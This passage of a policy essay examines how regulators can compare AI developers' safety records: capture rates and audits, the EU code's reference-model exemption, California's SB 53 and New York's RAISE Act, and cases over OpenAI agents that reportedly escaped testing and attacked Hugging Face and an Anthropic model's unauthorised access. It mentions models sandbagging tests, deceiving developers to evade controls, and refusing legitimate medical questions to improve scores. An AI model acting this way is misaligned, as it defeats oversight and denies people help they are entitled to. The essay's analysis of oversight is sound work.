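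Regulators rarely know the capture rates, but they need only the highest plausible rate for the developer that reports more, which cannot exceed 100%, and the lowest plausible rate for the developer that reports less. If A might capture every event, regulators can conclude from its higher reported rate that it is more dangerous only if B captures more than two-thirds of its own events.

An audit can supply these limits. Auditors search the same conversations by their own method and check how many of the harmful answers they find were already in the developer's count. Suppose they find 100 at each developer, of which A had counted 90 and B had counted 40. A's true rate is then about 9/0.9, or 10, and B's is about 6/0.4, or 15, which reverses the ranking. Allowing for sampling error, B counted between 30% and 50% of its harmful answers, so its true rate is between 12 and 20. A's is between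 about 9 and 11, so the new order is fairly secure.

If the auditors find only 20 harmful answers at B, and B had counted 8 of them, the estimated capture rate is still 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 60%, so the ranking remains uncertain.

| B's capture rate | B's true rate per million | Compared with A's true rate of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 20 | B is twice as dangerous |
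| 40% | 15 | B is 50% more dangerous |
| 60% | 10 | Equal |
| 80% | 7.5 | B is 25% less dangerous |

Auditors cannot find rare events by reading conversations at random. If an event occurs in 10 of every million conversations, they would have to read about 10 million conversations to find 100 cases. They need their own detector, and if it misses the same subtle cases as the developers' detectors, they will overestimate both developers' capture rates. Auditors can also check a detector by planting artificial cases in the data, provided these are as hard to notice as real ones.

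Differences other than detection raise the ratio needed to show that A's product is worse. If A's users may send requests up to 1.4 times as risky as B's, the reported ratio has to exceed 2.25 × 1.4, or 3.15. False alarms have to be subtracted before the ratio is calculated, and the counts have to be large enough to rule out chance.

Of the two earlier cases, the ranking of American hospitals by blood clot rate fails the test. The hospitals that scanned most recorded 2.7 times as many clots as those that scanned least, but they did 5.2 times as many scans, so detection could explain the whole difference. The conclusion that Waymo's cars had a lower crash rate than human drivers passes. In the Insurance Institute's study, human drivers had 3.2 times as many police-reportable crashes per mile. Even if the police recorded every human crash, Waymo would have had to leave out more than two-thirds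 of its comparable crashes to create that difference, which is implausible for cars full of sensors.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU code

The European Union's code of practice lets developers use a comparison between models to reduce the scrutiny they face. The code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter applies only to the few developers that make the most advanced models, according to the European Commission.

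The provisions are in an appendix to the safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. A developer first picks a "safe reference model" for a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons. The reference must meet three conditions:

- it went on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has completed the full risk assessment, its risks were found acceptable and the EU's AI Office has received the report on it;
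- the developer has "sufficient visibility into the model's characteristics", including its abilities, tendencies and safeguards;
- there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

Under the second condition, the code assumes that a developer knows enough about every model it made itself. It assumes the same about another company's model only if the developer has all the information needed to assess that model fully, including its parameters, the numbers that determine how the model works. Competitors seldom share their parameters. Downloadable parameters alone may not be enough, because a full assessment also needs other information. A developer could still try to show sufficient visibility into another company's model in some other way, but it would have to allow a wide safety margin for what it did not know.

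A new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm, knows of no difference that would materially increase the risk, and finds that its scores on relevant quick tests are "lower than or equal to" the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. Lower scores are better because the tests measure dangerous abilities. A developer may disregard minor increases in ability that don't materially increase the risk.

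This within-developer comparison also depends on a judgment about the level of risk, so being safer than an unacceptable predecessor is not enough. The weak point is an exception that lets models released before July 2025 serve as references without having gone through the code's assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to think they are unsafe.

A gradual increase in danger could also go unnoticed over a chain of comparisons. Ten successive increases of 2% in some dangerous ability add up to 22%. Samwald and colleagues seem to prevent this by requiring that a newer reference model has completed the full assessment. Their appendix describes exempted parts of an assessment as still to be completed if the exemption lapses. Together, these rules imply that a developer cannot use one exempted model as the reference for the next, though the appendix does not state this outright.

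The developer gets less scrutiny, but not permission to release. It doesn't have to have independent evaluators test the model for that danger before release, or give outside evaluators free access afterwards. If the model qualifies for every danger the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report and doesn't have to publish a summary of it. If the reference later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or meet the full requirements.

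Most leading new models would not qualify, because they are more capable than their predecessors. The provisions are more useful for smaller models and modest updates. They also depend on accurate test scores. A model that recognised a test and deliberately did badly would look safer than it was, and might then be exempt from the independent testing most likely to detect this. The code requires developers to minimise this risk in their tests.

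A separate exemption does allow comparison with other developers. A developer need not follow the code's rules on protecting a model from theft if the model is less capable than at least one whose parameters anyone can download. The exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing such a model. Comparing capabilities also requires less trust than comparing safety records, since the developer can download the other model and test both in the same way. However, the code does not specify whether the exemption applies if the model is worse at most tasks but better at one dangerous one.

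The code sets no common numerical limit on risk. Each developer defines its own risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one that its model has not reached, and explains why these tiers keep the risk acceptable. The AI Office receives every developer's reports, with details of how the tests were run and at least five random samples of answers from each relevant test. It can therefore check whether two developers' results are comparable, but it should not assume that their second tiers are equivalent.

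### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act let regulators compare

California's main law on advanced AI, *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), also lets developers set many of their own rules. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but they choose the thresholds in it. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model and, about every three months, send the state a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally.

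These documents allow a limited comparison over time. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so outsiders can see when a threshold has changed. But the law does not require the developer to run the same tests on each model or to run new tests on old models.

Comparing developers is harder because the state can fine each one up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. A developer that promises to stop at a low threshold can therefore be fined for conduct that is lawful for one that promised less. Counting violations would make the developer with the stricter framework look worse and give developers a reason to promise little.

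Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers theft of a model, tampering with it, or loss of control over it, if death or injury results. It also covers harm from a catastrophe, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion of damage, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Because the definition is so narrow, most developers will probably report no incidents in most years. Regulators cannot rank developers on counts of zero or one, especially since the law does not require developers to report how much their models are used.

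The office knows which developer filed each report, but the public will not, because the reports are exempt from public records law and the annual summary the office will publish from January 2027 will contain only "anonymized and aggregated information". The public could follow the industry total, but not one developer's trend. The total could also rise only because more developers had become large enough for the law to cover them.

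New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has similar size thresholds. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and that the reports will also be exempt from public records law. Davis Polk notes that large developers must follow their published frameworks as well as write them. The state's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

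New York may eventually be able to compare developers better than California can. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) explains that the final law lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services make rules. A summary by Alston & Bird, written before the final amendment, listed setting standards for incident reporting as one of the department's tasks. If the office can still set such standards, it could define near misses, require developers to report how much their models are used, and ask developers how they search for incidents. Near misses are more common than disasters, so tracking them would reveal trends sooner.

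States could also check reports against one another. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes sharing confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulation. If a developer reported an incident to one state but not to another that required the same report, officials would learn something about the developer's capture rate that neither state could learn alone.

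Incident counts can be compared only if they use the same definition of an incident. The EU code requires a report within five days if a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone is hurt. A developer could therefore report several incidents to the EU and none to California in the same year without hiding anything.

### The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic

The first major enforcement actions over AI agents that escaped their tests are based on particular events, not on trends or rankings. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, that its agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days in July, and that OpenAI learned of this only when Hugging Face told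 it. It also alleges other attacks, including some on foreign government health databases and on OpenAI's own systems.

The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. To win on these claims, it must prove what OpenAI did, knew and told people, but not that OpenAI is more dangerous than Anthropic or Google, or that OpenAI's models are getting worse. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit relies on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The suit seeks court orders, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation the state proves.

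Ranking developers by their public disclosures would be unsafe, as one allegation shows. Xinhua reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If this is true, the public count covered about a third of the incidents OpenAI knew about, and perhaps a smaller share of those that occurred. A competitor that had 40 incidents, about half as many, and disclosed them all would look worse than OpenAI. The trend in OpenAI's own disclosures could also be misleading. If it had 60 incidents next year and disclosed 50, its public count would nearly double while the true number fell by about a quarter.

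In Europe, no formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic was open in early December 2026. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to investigate both companies, possibly starting that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies. *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the questions concerned the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

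Requesting information was a proportionate response to two serious events. A fine, which can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales, would require much more evidence. The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Even an accurate incident rate cannot settle that legal question, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises. Stanciuc reports that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

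### Do trends reward a bad start?

A developer that goes from 100 events per million to 50 has improved more than one that goes from 10 to 9, but its product is still more than five times as dangerous. If regulators rewarded percentage improvement, they would favor the first developer and encourage others to start with high rates. The second developer also has less room to improve, and its progress is harder to prove because it has fewer events.

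This is a sound objection to using trends to grant permits or to decide who is safest. It is weaker if every developer must first meet the same minimum standard. A regulator could then use the trend for smaller decisions, such as how soon to inspect a developer again. Medicare has a better case than AI regulators for rewarding improvement at weak performers, because closing weak hospitals would leave patients without care. AI regulators don't have the same reason to tolerate a dangerous model, because its users can usually switch to another.

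### Equal treatment and selective enforcement

OpenAI objects that California has singled it out. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that every major AI lab has identified the same problem. If so, that is a reason to investigate the other labs too, but it does not rebut the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards.

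The objection would be stronger if California claimed that OpenAI was the most dangerous lab. Suppose OpenAI lost control 80 times in a million test runs and a competitor 40 times in 100,000. OpenAI would have twice as many incidents but a fifth of the competitor's rate. To call OpenAI worse, the state would need to know how many runs each company made and what share of its incidents each recorded. It can ask a court to stop an unsafe practice without that information.

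Equal treatment does require common rules, so developers should have the same duty to report, the same definition of an incident and the same legal limits. When one developer has a serious incident, a regulator can ask them all the same questions, which reduces the risk of punishing only the developer whose failure became public. But common rules do not guarantee comparable figures, as the four American medical centres' counts of central-line infections showed. Regulators also have to check how developers apply the rules before using the figures to rank them.

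### Whether public rankings lead to improvement

Even an imprecise ranking might do good if it embarrassed organisations into becoming safer. The evidence from hospitals and schools gives this argument some support.

*Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2003) compared Wisconsin hospitals whose safety results an employers' group had published with hospitals that received their results privately or not at all. The hospitals with published results made more effort to improve. *A Natural Experiment in School Accountability* (Burgess, Wilson and Worth, 2013) compared pupils in Wales, which stopped publishing school league tables in 2001, with similar pupils in England, which continued. The Welsh pupils made less progress after the change, except at the schools that had ranked highest.

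The results for heart surgery are less clear. Hannan, Kilburn and colleagues (1994) found that New York's adjusted death rate fell by 41% in the three years after 1989, from 4.17% to 2.45%, as the state began publishing results. The unadjusted rate fell by only 21%, from 3.52% to 2.78%, so much of the adjusted fall came from an increase in recorded illness. Hospitals may have exaggerated some of that illness to improve their adjusted rates. Ghali, Ash and colleagues (1997) found a similar decline in Massachusetts, which was not publishing hospitals' results at the time, so New York might have improved without publication.

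Publishing surgeons' or hospitals' results may even have harmed some patients. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared New York and Pennsylvania, which published such results, with other states. It concluded that the reports led doctors to choose healthier patients for heart surgery, and that sicker patients did worse as a result. An AI developer could similarly improve its score by refusing difficult but legitimate medical questions.

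These studies support publishing results more than they support publishing exact ranks. The Wisconsin report put hospitals in broad groups, which was enough to prompt them to act. Regulators could publish audited rates for AI developers in similar groups, with each developer's capture rate beside them, so that a developer could not move up a group by detecting less. They would also have to make participation compulsory, as it was for New York's hospitals, because developers could otherwise withdraw, as xAI did when it stopped answering the AI Safety Index's survey.
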